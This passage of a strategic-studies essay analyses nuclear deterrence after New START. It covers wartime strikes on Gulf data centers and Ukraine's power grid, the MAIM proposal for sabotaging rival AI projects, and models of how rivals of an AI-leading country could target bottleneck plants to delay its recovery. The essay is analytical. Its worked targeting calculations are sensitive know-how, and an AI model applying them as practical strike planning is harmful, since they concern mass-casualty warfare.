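| China | 24 | 600 | 600 |

The American figure has changed little. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association counted about 1,800 promptly deliverable warheads. China's stockpile has probably grown, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. The Biden administration had promised to respect the limits only while the treaty lasted. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no binding agreement. China never accepted any such limits.

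No treaty now caps the number of warheads any of the three may deploy. Some older commitments remain, such as the one between Washington and Moscow to notify each other before missile launches, but they don't restrict numbers. Congress has paid for work to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and has told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its land-based missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, by August Trump had spoken of new talks but had taken no meaningful steps toward sustained negotiations.

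### What retargeting costs

A country that aims a warhead at a refinery has one fewer to aim at cities or enemy forces. How much it gives up depends on how many warheads it can deliver. That may be far fewer than it owns, because an enemy may destroy some before launch and intercept others, and some will fail.

In two American studies, the Office of Technology Assessment's scenario used 80 warheads to attack refineries, and the MIT group's used 239 to attack liquid fuel. Both studies describe the economy of several decades ago, so the shares below are only illustrative.

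| Warheads a country can deliver | Share needed for the refinery attack | Share needed for the wider fuel attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | More than it has |
| 300 | 27% | 80% |
| 600 | 13% | 40% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 16% |

A country with 100 warheads would have to give up most of its other targets to attack an adversary's means of recovery, which would weaken its threat against cities. In a simulation by McKinzie and colleagues, either 150 Minuteman warheads or 192 Trident warheads aimed at Russian cities caused more than 50 million casualties. A government that depends on such a threat to prevent war has good reason to keep its warheads aimed at cities. It would have to give up fewer targets where industry is close to cities, because a warhead aimed at a port city may also destroy the refinery.

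A planner with 1,500 warheads gives up much less to target an adversary's recovery, because the weapons can come from the least important targets. But large arsenals also have many targets to cover. McKinzie and colleagues simulated an attack on Russia's nuclear forces as they stood around 2000 using about 1,300 warheads, most of what the United States could deliver promptly today. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told Congress in April 2026 that the country must now prepare to deter two nuclear peers (*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*). If the strategy review reduces the emphasis on destroying enemy missiles, it could free many of those weapons for other targets or allow the United States to manage with fewer.

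A country could also build a small force around industrial targets from the start. The Federation of American Scientists proposed something like this for the United States in its study of minimal deterrence, and listed 12 Russian industrial sites as an illustration. A dozen warheads could do terrible damage and might well deter an attack. They would be much less likely to prevent recovery, since even the 80 warheads in the refinery scenario left a third of American refining capacity standing.

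## Data centers and power systems as wartime targets, 2022–2026

Two recent wars offer evidence from real attacks on modern infrastructure, whereas American analysts could only simulate attacks on refineries. Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, and Russia has bombed Ukraine's power system for years. Both countries used conventional weapons, so the evidence bears only partly on nuclear war, but it shows how long repairs take, which the simulations had to assume.

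### The strikes in the Gulf

A data center is a building full of computers that run software and store data, often for outside customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest company in this business, divides its data centers into regions and each region into "availability zones", which it keeps apart so that one accident should not disable more than one zone.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of AWS's three zones in the UAE went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

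*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers across the region lost banking, payment and delivery services and business software. The American military also rents computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected its work.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 23, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026). On April 2, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's center there. Around the same time, an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College note in an essay for the Modern War Institute that Iran also declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets.

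A truce held for part of the spring, but by July the two sides were fighting again. On July 21 the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, and it made a similar claim later that week. When *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported the first claim, neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed it. AWS's status page showed no sign of the strike, according to *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026). The site was already out of service, so another hit would have been hard to detect from outside.

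Amazon's repair estimates grew longer, and on April 30 it said that restoring the UAE region would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted there, and Amazon had stopped billing customers in the region.

On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones and replacing damaged equipment, and promised an update "in the coming months", according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Amazon had several reasons to go slowly, including the risk of another strike and a shortage of chips, so the delay does not show how fast a country could rebuild a data center if it had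 to.

Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did, by restoring backups or copying their data to AWS regions in other countries. Customers who had kept everything in one place, sometimes because the law required it, probably suffered most. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes firms that must either store data at home, where a missile may destroy it, or face heavy fines for copying it abroad.

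Iran gave three different reasons for its attacks, none of them related to postwar recovery. In March, the Fars news agency said Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In April, the IRGC described its attack as retaliation for assassinations of Iranians, in a statement carried by China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July, Iran said it was responding to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Under the rules that American military lawyers apply, only the reason given in March could justify striking a data center, and only if the center was actually linked to military operations.

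### Repair under attack in Ukraine

Russia's campaign against Ukrainian electricity has been much larger and longer. The table shows Ukraine's generating capacity over time, excluding most wind and solar power.

| Time | Available capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | About 38 |
| After the first year of war | About 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | About 12 |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | About 15 |
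| Before the winter of 2025–26 | About 17.6 (expected) |
| Late January 2026 | About 12 |

The first four figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The fifth, a government forecast, comes from Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026), and the last comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week*. These sources may not count exactly the same plants. The large first-year loss includes power stations that Russia occupied, among them Europe's largest nuclear plant, so it overstates the loss from bombing alone.

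Ukrainian crews twice rebuilt a good part of the country's lost power capacity, and each time Russia destroyed much of it again. In January 2026 the economy minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said that Russia had damaged 8.5 gigawatts of capacity since October, much of which Ukraine had already restored once. United24 Media's *The cycle keeps repeating* also quotes him as saying that protecting the plants would cost less than rebuilding them, but that Ukraine did not have enough air defenses. More than 20 missile and drone attacks since 2022 have damaged or destroyed up to 90 percent of one power station's capacity. According to CE Report's *Ukraine races to restore power plant hit by Russian strikes*, the government still expected to have most of it running by the next winter.

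Official reports give a rough estimate of how fast crews repaired the damage. On March 5 the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported that Russia had damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity during the winter and that crews had partly restored 3.5. A month later Kyrychenko (2026), in *Ukrainian energy workers restore more than 4 GW of generation*, put the restored amount at just over 4. Crews had therefore repaired about half a gigawatt of the 5.5 still out of action, or 9 percent, in a month. Delo.ua reported in *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону* that the government planned to restore 6.2 gigawatts before the next heating season began in the autumn, which would also require repairing about 9 percent of the remaining damage each month.

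If each month crews restore a fraction r of the damaged capacity and attacks disable a fraction a of the working capacity, the working share settles at r/(a + r), where repairs equal losses. In the table, r is 10 percent, close to the Ukrainian rate.

| Working capacity disabled each month | Share working in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2% | 83% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |

In the model, if the attacks stop when half the system is working, 86 percent of it will be working a year later. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep attacking, as American bombers did at Leuna. The model is crude, because crews repair the easiest damage first and may run out of spare parts, which would slow later repairs, and because Russia attacked in waves. But it shows why the 9 gigawatts of total damage can't simply be subtracted from Ukraine's capacity to find what was left. Capacity fell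 by only about 5.6 gigawatts between the autumn forecast and late January, partly because Russia was hitting some plants for the second or third time.

The campaign has hurt Ukraine badly without stopping its economy or its war effort. At −20°C, the country needed about 18 gigawatts of power and could generate about 12 itself, plus imports. Kyiv and other cities had long outages, and some districts lost heating. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, nevertheless concluded that Russia had again failed to paralyze the system. Gasoline and diesel supplies held up because they came from many places. A joint assessment by the World Bank, the Ukrainian government and others put the direct damage to the energy sector at close to $25 billion and the cost of rebuilding at nearly $91 billion.

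The attacks have continued. On October 19, 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that overnight strikes had cut power to at least 550,000 families, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*.

### What carries over to nuclear war

Of the evidence from these attacks, repair times apply best to nuclear war, as minimums. A power station that takes a year to repair after drone and missile strikes would almost certainly take at least as long after a nuclear explosion, which would destroy the whole building and everything near it. The Ukrainian plants resumed operation partly because each strike left something to repair, much as the machine tools at Schweinfurt had survived when the buildings around them were wrecked. A nuclear weapon would leave much less. It would also kill many of the repair crews, might leave the site radioactive, and could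 damage distant electronics through its electromagnetic pulse.

Both recoveries depended on help from places that were not under attack. AWS customers moved to other regions, and Ukraine imported electricity and equipment from the rest of Europe. A country that had lost most of its large cities in a day might have no spare capacity at home, and its allies might be in the same condition.

The pattern of repeated attacks applies less well to nuclear war. Russia can build more drones every month and attack again, but a nuclear power would have to keep warheads in reserve, along with the means to launch them and to see what its enemy had rebuilt. Ukraine's experience is therefore less like the single massive attack in the SIOP than like the long campaigns that American officials admitted in 1978 they had not studied.

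### What is concentrated, and how long it takes to replace

A country loses more in such an attack when fewer places make the things it needs. The largest AI data center in operation uses an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to a September 2026 ranking by the research group Epoch AI. Vogt and Kollars's figures imply that all the world's data centers use about 100 gigawatts, so the largest site accounts for about 1 percent of the total and a somewhat larger share of AI computing. Developers have announced American campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts, which would concentrate computing much more if they are completed.

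The next table combines figures from Epoch AI, the International Federation of Robotics and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie with common industry estimates. Most are for 2024 or 2025.

| Asset | Concentration | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing | About 75% of known AI supercomputer capacity in the United States, 15% in China | About four months at best in an existing building; usually one to three years for a large new site |
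| Most advanced processor chips | About 90% made in Taiwan | Three to five years for a new plant |
| Industrial robots | China installed 54% of the world's new robots in 2024 | Nearly nine years to replace the world's stock at the 2024 rate of production |
| Large power transformers | The United States imports about 80% of its supply | Two and a half years from order to delivery |
| Large gas turbines | Three companies make most of them | Three to seven years from order to delivery |

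Data centers are among the quicker things on this list to replace, as long as someone can supply the chips. The world's output of AI chips has been at least doubling every year, which makes each year's production about as large as that of all earlier years combined. An intact chip industry could therefore replace every AI chip in the world in about a year. Replacing the world's factory robots would take nearly nine years at the 2024 rate, when factories installed 542,000 and had about 4.7 million in use.

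Chip plants would take much longer to rebuild. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, began building its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there late in 2024. It did this in peacetime, with suppliers from several continents, including some that have no competitors. A country trying to rebuild a chip plant after a nuclear war would need those suppliers to have survived and to be willing to sell to it.

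Much of the delivery time for transformers and turbines is spent waiting in a queue, because utilities and data center companies are ordering more than the factories can make. A government could move to the front of the queue in an emergency. That would help a country that had lost ten large transformers, but a country that had lost several thousand would still have to wait for the factories to build them.

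### Factories without people

A country that hoped to rebuild fast with automated factories would want them to run with few workers and, ideally, to produce more factories. Running with few workers is already partly possible. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for years, and says some of its lines can run unattended for up to a month. Several Chinese electronics firms operate "dark factories", so called because nobody on the production floor needs the lights. People still design the products, maintain the machines, deal with unusual faults and organize supplies.

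No known factory can reproduce itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a study that NASA sponsored in 1980, described a factory on the Moon that would start with about 100 tons of equipment and copy itself in roughly a year. The engineers used "closure" to mean the share of its own parts and materials that such a factory could make. They thought it should aim for over 90 percent, with the rest, including the electronics that are hardest to make, coming from Earth.

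A modern robot plant falls far short of that. It assembles motors, gears, bearings, magnets and chips made by hundreds of other firms, which depend on mines, steelworks and chemical plants. Automating final assembly reduces the number of workers a country needs to assemble robots, but it helps little if the parts stop arriving. In 2026, automated factories could speed a recovery if the rest of the supply chain had survived, but they could not yet carry one out on their own.

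### The case for treating data centers as strategic targets

After the Gulf strikes, several analysts argued that data centers had become strategic targets. Vogt and Kollars point out that data centers are large, fixed and expensive, and that an attack on one harms every organization that relies on it. They expect data centers inside the United States and China to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks, but they worry that much of an economy may one day run on a few dozen huge campuses.

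Others emphasize the military uses of data centers. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, wrote that a wartime shortage of data storage and computing "could be catastrophic" (quoted in Ma 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). Experts told Axios that the Pentagon had little spare capacity to replace what it might lose. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, the chief executive of an American power company asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

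*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats AI as an instrument of national power. In its model, two rival countries each try to expand their supply of AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and each may try to reduce the other's. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it can help identify what a rival might attack but not estimate how much an attack would achieve.

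The Gulf strikes partly support these writers, since Amazon could not protect its sites or repair them quickly. But most customers carried on from elsewhere and the United States kept attacking Iran, which weakens the writers' case. The strikes hit general-purpose cloud centers, though, which run many small jobs that can be moved separately. A company that lost one of the few sites able to train the largest AI models would have fewer places to move its work.

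### Threatening sabotage to stop a lead

The best-known argument for targeting AI facilities predates the Gulf strikes and concerns peacetime. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers what would happen if one country seemed about to build an AI far more capable than any human. That country's rivals would fear that it might use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

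In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected rivals to sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. If every country knows this, none gains by making such a bid. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation of the great powers. A rival would start with spying and covert interference in AI training, and could then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. To keep such a conflict from spreading, they recommended that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build large data centers away from cities and allow some form of inspection.

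Critics have questioned almost every step in this argument. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that a government could not reliably tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. A decisive advance might come from a better method rather than a larger data center, and spies could easily miss it or report one that hadn't happened. Supporters can answer that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government has reason to hold back if it thinks its rivals might notice and act. But the same uncertainty could lead a frightened government to attack a project that posed no threat.

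Researchers at RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM a country would have to strike first, against a rival that had attacked nobody and might have nuclear weapons, which makes the threat less believable. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the proposal later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The strongest points in its favor are that most of the early steps fall well short of bombing and that a government facing what it regards as permanent domination might accept large risks. These points make covert sabotage plausible, but they are weaker evidence that a threat of missile strikes would keep the peace.

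Another objection is that the effects of sabotage may not last. A company can copy a trained model in hours and run it somewhere else, and it can move or harden its computers if it expects an attack. The experience of AWS customers supports this. But a temporary delay can be enough for the saboteur. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay removes the lead, and the saboteur can try again.

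Many security experts want the opposite of what MAIM requires. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. If the United States succeeded, its rivals' threat of sabotage would lose much of its force, weakening whatever restraint the threat imposes.

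### Two different aims

MAIM and recovery targeting both involve attacks on data centers, but they have different purposes and therefore different targets. A saboteur under MAIM acts in peacetime to keep one country from pulling ahead. The useful targets are the few sites where companies train the most advanced models, the models themselves, and the researchers' work. A delay of months may be enough, and heavy casualties would defeat the purpose by starting a war.

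An attacker who wanted to prevent recovery after a nuclear war would care most about destroying what takes years to replace. On the figures above, that means chip plants, turbines and transformers more than data centers. The attacker would also have much less reason to single out the sites that train new models, because a country could use an existing model to plan repairs or run factories, and this takes less computing than training a new one. If copies of the model survived, some of that work could continue on whatever smaller data centers still had power.

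## Would rivals of an AI leader aim at its means of rebuilding?

A country that led in AI might one day be able to replace most of its industry within a few years of a nuclear strike. Its government would then have less reason to fear retaliation. Rivals could respond by aiming some of their weapons at whatever made the recovery fast. Whether that made retaliation as threatening as before would depend mainly on how many places the recovery relied on and how many weapons could reach them.

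### The case for rebuilding fast

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries and resemble the tables behind most recovery models. In his model, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and because there would be no one to staff extra factories. An automated economy could build its own workers, so it could put nearly all its output into new capacity. *The Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves in about a year using current physical technology.

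Nobody has built such an economy. Binder does not discuss nuclear war, so applying his growth rate to recovery is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Suppose an attack on cities destroys half of a country's industry. The country would need a little over seven years to regain its old output at the 10 percent annual growth implied by SRI's 1973 model, but one year if output doubled annually.

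Automation would also remove some obstacles that made recovery doubtful in the older models. In Winter's model, the economy had to feed its workers before it could invest, and it failed if its stocks ran out first. Robots need power and spare parts but no food, so production could grow from a much smaller surviving base, although the human survivors would still have to eat. Losing skilled workers would matter less because much of the skill would be in AI models, and could be restored from a single copy of them in a bunker or an allied country.

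A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the prospect of losing 99 percent of its own side might not deter an AI that could completely destroy its enemy. AI systems can be dispersed and restored from backup, and the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition. If it doubled every year, it would return to its original size in 6.6 years.

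Longer works on AI and nuclear deterrence have focused on other ways of escaping retaliation. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argued that a country with a large lead in AI might find and destroy most of its rival's weapons and intercept the rest. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours that this would be extremely hard to do with enough confidence. None of them discussed rebuilding. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) described the traditional premise that a superpower that attacked another could expect the defender to destroy it in return. Recovery-based damage limitation challenges that premise, because a country might rebuild its industry quickly.

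The argument is strongest when the two approaches are combined. A first strike and missile defenses reduce the number of weapons that arrive, so more industry survives, and fast growth shortens the time needed to replace the rest. A government that expected to lose a few cities and a year or two of growth might run risks it would never run if it expected to lose a generation. This combined argument is also an inference from its separate parts.

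### The reply

American officials considered the same reply in the late 1970s, when they asked whether retargeting could offset Soviet civil defense. The closest recent writing is about an earlier stage of the competition. Pimpale expects that major powers worried about their deterrents will have an incentive to "target the AI and semiconductor bases" of their adversaries. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the argument behind MAIM, the threat of peacetime sabotage. An attack on recovery would instead come as retaliation in a nuclear war. The idea that rivals would plan for it is extrapolated from Cold War practice.

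Rivals of an AI leader would have good reason to plan attacks on its means of rebuilding. Reassigning a weapon costs very little compared with building one, and by the mid-1970s Soviet crews could switch missiles between stored sets of targets. A rival could also announce the change, since the threat can deter the leader only if the leader knows about it.

### A hypothetical attack

If a fraction s of capacity survives and doubles every D years, the time it takes to return to its old level is

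T = D × log2(1/s) + W

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. For example, if a quarter of capacity survives, it has to double twice. W is any time the country spends waiting to replace a bottleneck before growth can begin.

In a hypothetical case, the leader has either 200 or 2,000 equally productive sites, and its capacity doubles every year. The rival has 400 weapons, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying the site it is aimed at.

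| Leader's sites | How the rival uses 400 weapons | Capacity left | Delay with no bottleneck | Delay with a three-year bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Two on every site | 4% | 4.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 2,000 | One on each of 400 sites | 84% | 0.25 years | 3.25 years |

If there are 200 sites and the rival aims two weapons at each, a site has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent chance of surviving. If there are 2,000, the rival destroys 320 and leaves 1,600 untouched. To leave only 4 percent of the 2,000 standing, it would need 4,000 weapons, more than the entire American military stockpile.

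A delay of 0.25 years is too short to take literally. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. A country that had lost 16 percent of its capacity could run its remaining plants harder for a while, but it could not replace the lost ones in three months.

The doubling time matters as much as the damage. The next table shows the same two attacks with other values of D and no bottleneck.

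| Doubling time | Basis | Delay with 4% left | Delay with 84% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy | 4.6 years | 0.25 years |
| 20 months | The same economy reinvesting half its output | 7.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 years | Roughly Binder's estimate without fossil fuels | 9.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 7.3 years | Growth of 10 percent a year, as in SRI's model | 34 years | 1.8 years |

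A bombed country might well grow more slowly than the first row suggests, because it would have to divert output from new factories to housing and feeding its survivors. Binder also expects electricity generation to grow slowly at the start of an industrial build-out, with the first doubling taking about four years. If an attack destroyed mainly power stations, the early years of recovery could be similarly slow.

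Still, further damage is an inefficient way to delay an economy that doubles every year, because destroying half of whatever is left adds only one more year of delay. A rival would do better to target something the leader could not replace quickly.

### Waiting for one product

The three-year bottleneck in the first table makes the delay about two-thirds longer when the leader has 200 sites and thirteen times as long when it has 2,000. Three years is near the low end for building an advanced chip plant, and some large gas turbines take longer than that to arrive.

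A rival might need few weapons to cause such a wait. Suppose all 2,000 sites depend on a part made in ten plants. Aiming two weapons at each plant would give the rival about a 66 percent chance of destroying all ten, and aiming three at each would give it about a 92 percent chance. Thirty weapons could therefore delay recovery by three years, while 400 spread across the other sites would delay it by three months.

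In Clancy and Naugle's model of peacetime growth, a country needs AI chips, electricity and water together, and each takes a different length of time to add. A country with plenty of chips can still stop growing if it lacks the power or cooling water to run them. An attacker could exploit these differences by destroying the input that takes longest to replace.

The leader could protect itself with a stockpile of parts, as the Germans did with ball bearings after the raids on Schweinfurt. After a very heavy attack the stockpile could be small, because a shrunken economy uses few parts. If 4 percent of capacity survives and doubles every year, and each unit of output needs the same number of parts as before, about five months of prewar supply will last for three years of growth. After the lighter attack, which leaves 84 percent, the same stock would run out in about five months.

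Chips are small enough to store in many places. Spare turbines and large transformers are bulky, expensive and harder to hide, so power supply might remain a bottleneck even if the leader had stored enough chips. The leader could also look for substitutes, which the Cold War models suggest would become easier to find over time. The full three-year wait assumes that the leader has neither stocks nor substitutes.

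### Restarting the clock

A rival could hold back some weapons and use them on whatever the leader rebuilt. Suppose it fires 200 of its 400 weapons at the 200 sites, one at each, and leaves 20 percent of prewar capacity. Without another attack, the leader would recover in 2.3 years. The rival waits about sixteen months, until half of prewar capacity is running again at 100 sites, and then fires two weapons at each of those. This leaves 2 percent of prewar capacity, and recovery takes another 5.6 years. The total delay is about seven years, compared with 4.6 if the rival had fired all 400 weapons at once.

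The improvement comes from knowing which sites survived. In the single attack, about 160 of the 400 weapons go to sites that one weapon would have destroyed. A rival that could see at once which 40 sites had survived the first 200 weapons would not need to wait sixteen months. It could aim five of the remaining weapons at each and have nearly a 99 percent chance of destroying them all.

Repeated attacks on a bottleneck would use even fewer weapons. The rival could attack the ten plants three times with thirty weapons each time, waiting after each attack until the replacements were about to open. Those ninety weapons could cause a nine-year delay. The chance that all three attacks would destroy every plant is about 79 percent.

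These are probably the least realistic results in the example, because they require weapons, communications and sensors to survive for years in a country that has suffered a nuclear attack. In 1978 American reviewers found that their own secure reserve force could not be relied on over weeks or months. An AI leader would also be using its recovering industry to hunt for the rival's reserve throughout that time. A few surviving submarines might still make the leader hesitate to rebuild a vital plant in the open.

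### Finding the right sites

Factories are much easier to find than submarines or mobile missile launchers because they don't move, and large ones need roads, power lines and a lot of land. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an industrial explosion would change the physical environment in ways other countries could see, whereas a breakthrough in analyzing intelligence could remain secret. Rivals would therefore probably notice the leader's new industry early enough to start planning against it.

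Identifying the bottlenecks is harder. Cold War analysts missed some necessary supplies even when they studied their own country. A rival would need to know which plants supplied which others, how much each had in stock and what could replace it. Its own AI might help work this out from trade records and satellite images. But Binder expects technology to change radically within a few doublings, so a target list for an automated economy could go out of date much faster than the lists American planners drew up in 1975.

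The leader could also use deception. Lalwani described low-tech ways of protecting missile launchers, such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and the same methods might hide small workshops or stores of parts. They would do little to hide a power station or a chip plant. Rebuilt sites would be even harder to find during a war, because each side would have a reason to attack the other's satellites.

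### Giving up other targets

As with refineries, how much a country gives up by retargeting warheads depends on the size of its arsenal. A country that can deliver 1,500 warheads could easily spare 30 for ten vital plants. Using 400 would be a serious commitment for that country and impossible for one with 100.

Whether a rival would aim at the leader's means of rebuilding also depends on how close the plants are to cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises building large data centers away from cities, which has an unintended side effect. If the leader built its automated industry in deserts and other empty country, a rival would have to choose between threatening the leader's people and threatening its recovery.

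### Building more weapons

A rival could avoid that choice by enlarging its arsenal, and no treaty now limits how many warheads the United States, Russia or China may deploy. Pimpale analyzes such a contest using the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, defense is a losing strategy. If AI cuts the price of the leader's interceptors to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader can afford to stop them.

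Factories shift the ratio further in the leader's favor, though this is an extension of Pimpale's argument. Unlike an interceptor, a factory is useful even if no one attacks. The leader would therefore add potential targets simply by growing, while the rival would have to pay for each extra warhead. If the leader doubled its industry every year and put all the new capacity at new sites of the same size, it would go from 200 sites to 2,000 in a little over three years. The Pentagon's forecast for 2030 implies that China's stockpile is growing fast enough to double in about seven years.

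American analysts in 1978 also found this kind of dispersal the hardest protection to offset. However, small plants are often less efficient than large ones and need more transport between them. Dispersing assembly plants also gives the leader little protection if they all depend on one chip factory or one stretch of the power grid. In the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder explained why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. Such buildings would be quick to replace but would probably resist blast poorly, so a single weapon could destroy more of them if they stood close together.

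Nuclear forces also change slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They recommend developing a wide variety of new weapons instead of relying on improving old ones. They think that constant innovation could probably always preserve the United States' ability to respond in a way an aggressor would find unacceptable, at the risk of a destabilizing arms race. They were writing about American security, but a rival could follow the same advice, though it would find this much harder without capable AI of its own.

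### Getting through

A list of recovery targets is useful to a rival only if the rival's weapons can survive a first strike and penetrate the leader's defenses. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 90 percent of them. It fires the remaining 100 at 100 of the leader's 200 sites, one at each, and defenses stop half. The attack destroys about 40 sites, which leaves the leader with 80 percent of its capacity and delays its rebuilding by four months.

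The rival could instead aim all 100 weapons at the ten bottleneck plants. Each weapon now has only a 40 percent chance of getting through and destroying its target, but ten weapons per plant still give a 94 percent chance of destroying all ten plants. Destroying them all would cause the three-year wait, but the attack would use every weapon the rival had left, whereas thirty would have been enough without defenses. A leader that knew its own bottlenecks would also put its best defenses around them, which could make even ten weapons per plant too few.

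Pimpale thinks that cheaper engineering could make such an effective first strike and defense possible, with radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. But Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could leave the rival with twice as many weapons as in the example. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times that number to stop a modern missile with a faster boost. Rivals would also have time to add warheads while the United States built its planned defense, which the Trump administration estimates will take three years, a figure the essay calls generous.

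A rival could bypass missile defenses with bombers, torpedoes or weapons smuggled in ahead of time. A few hidden weapons might be enough to destroy a handful of vital plants, though smuggling them in during peacetime would be extremely dangerous if the leader found out. They would be much less useful against thousands of scattered sites.

### Deterrence without a delay

A rival may not need to prevent recovery, because the deaths on the first day could be enough to deter. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought about this. People in the first, which is common among academics, think that being able to destroy 90 percent of an enemy's weapons makes little difference, since the other 10 percent would still be devastating. People in the second, whose views have long shaped American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

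Recovery-based damage limitation depends on the second view. It is weaker than destroying or intercepting weapons because it saves nobody from the initial attack. Even if an automated economy could double every year, the population would recover far more slowly. A country that lost 30 percent of its people would take about 36 years to regain its old population at 1 percent annual growth.

Experience with smaller nuclear powers also suggests that fear of immediate losses matters a lot. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet can do little to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. Both could rebuild from a North Korean attack far more easily than North Korea could rebuild from theirs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly questions whether winning a race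 to highly capable AI would let a country completely dominate the losers.

A reply to the comment under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deaths would deter less if the leader's government did not much value its people. It holds that a democracy would need near certainty of escaping a catastrophic response before using such an advantage, while an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms. It adds that automation gives any government a perverse reason to care less about civilians, because it no longer needs them to run its industry. Binder similarly worries that citizens who supply neither taxes nor soldiers could lose their influence over the state. Threats to factories and power stations might deter a government that cared little about its people more than threats to cities would.

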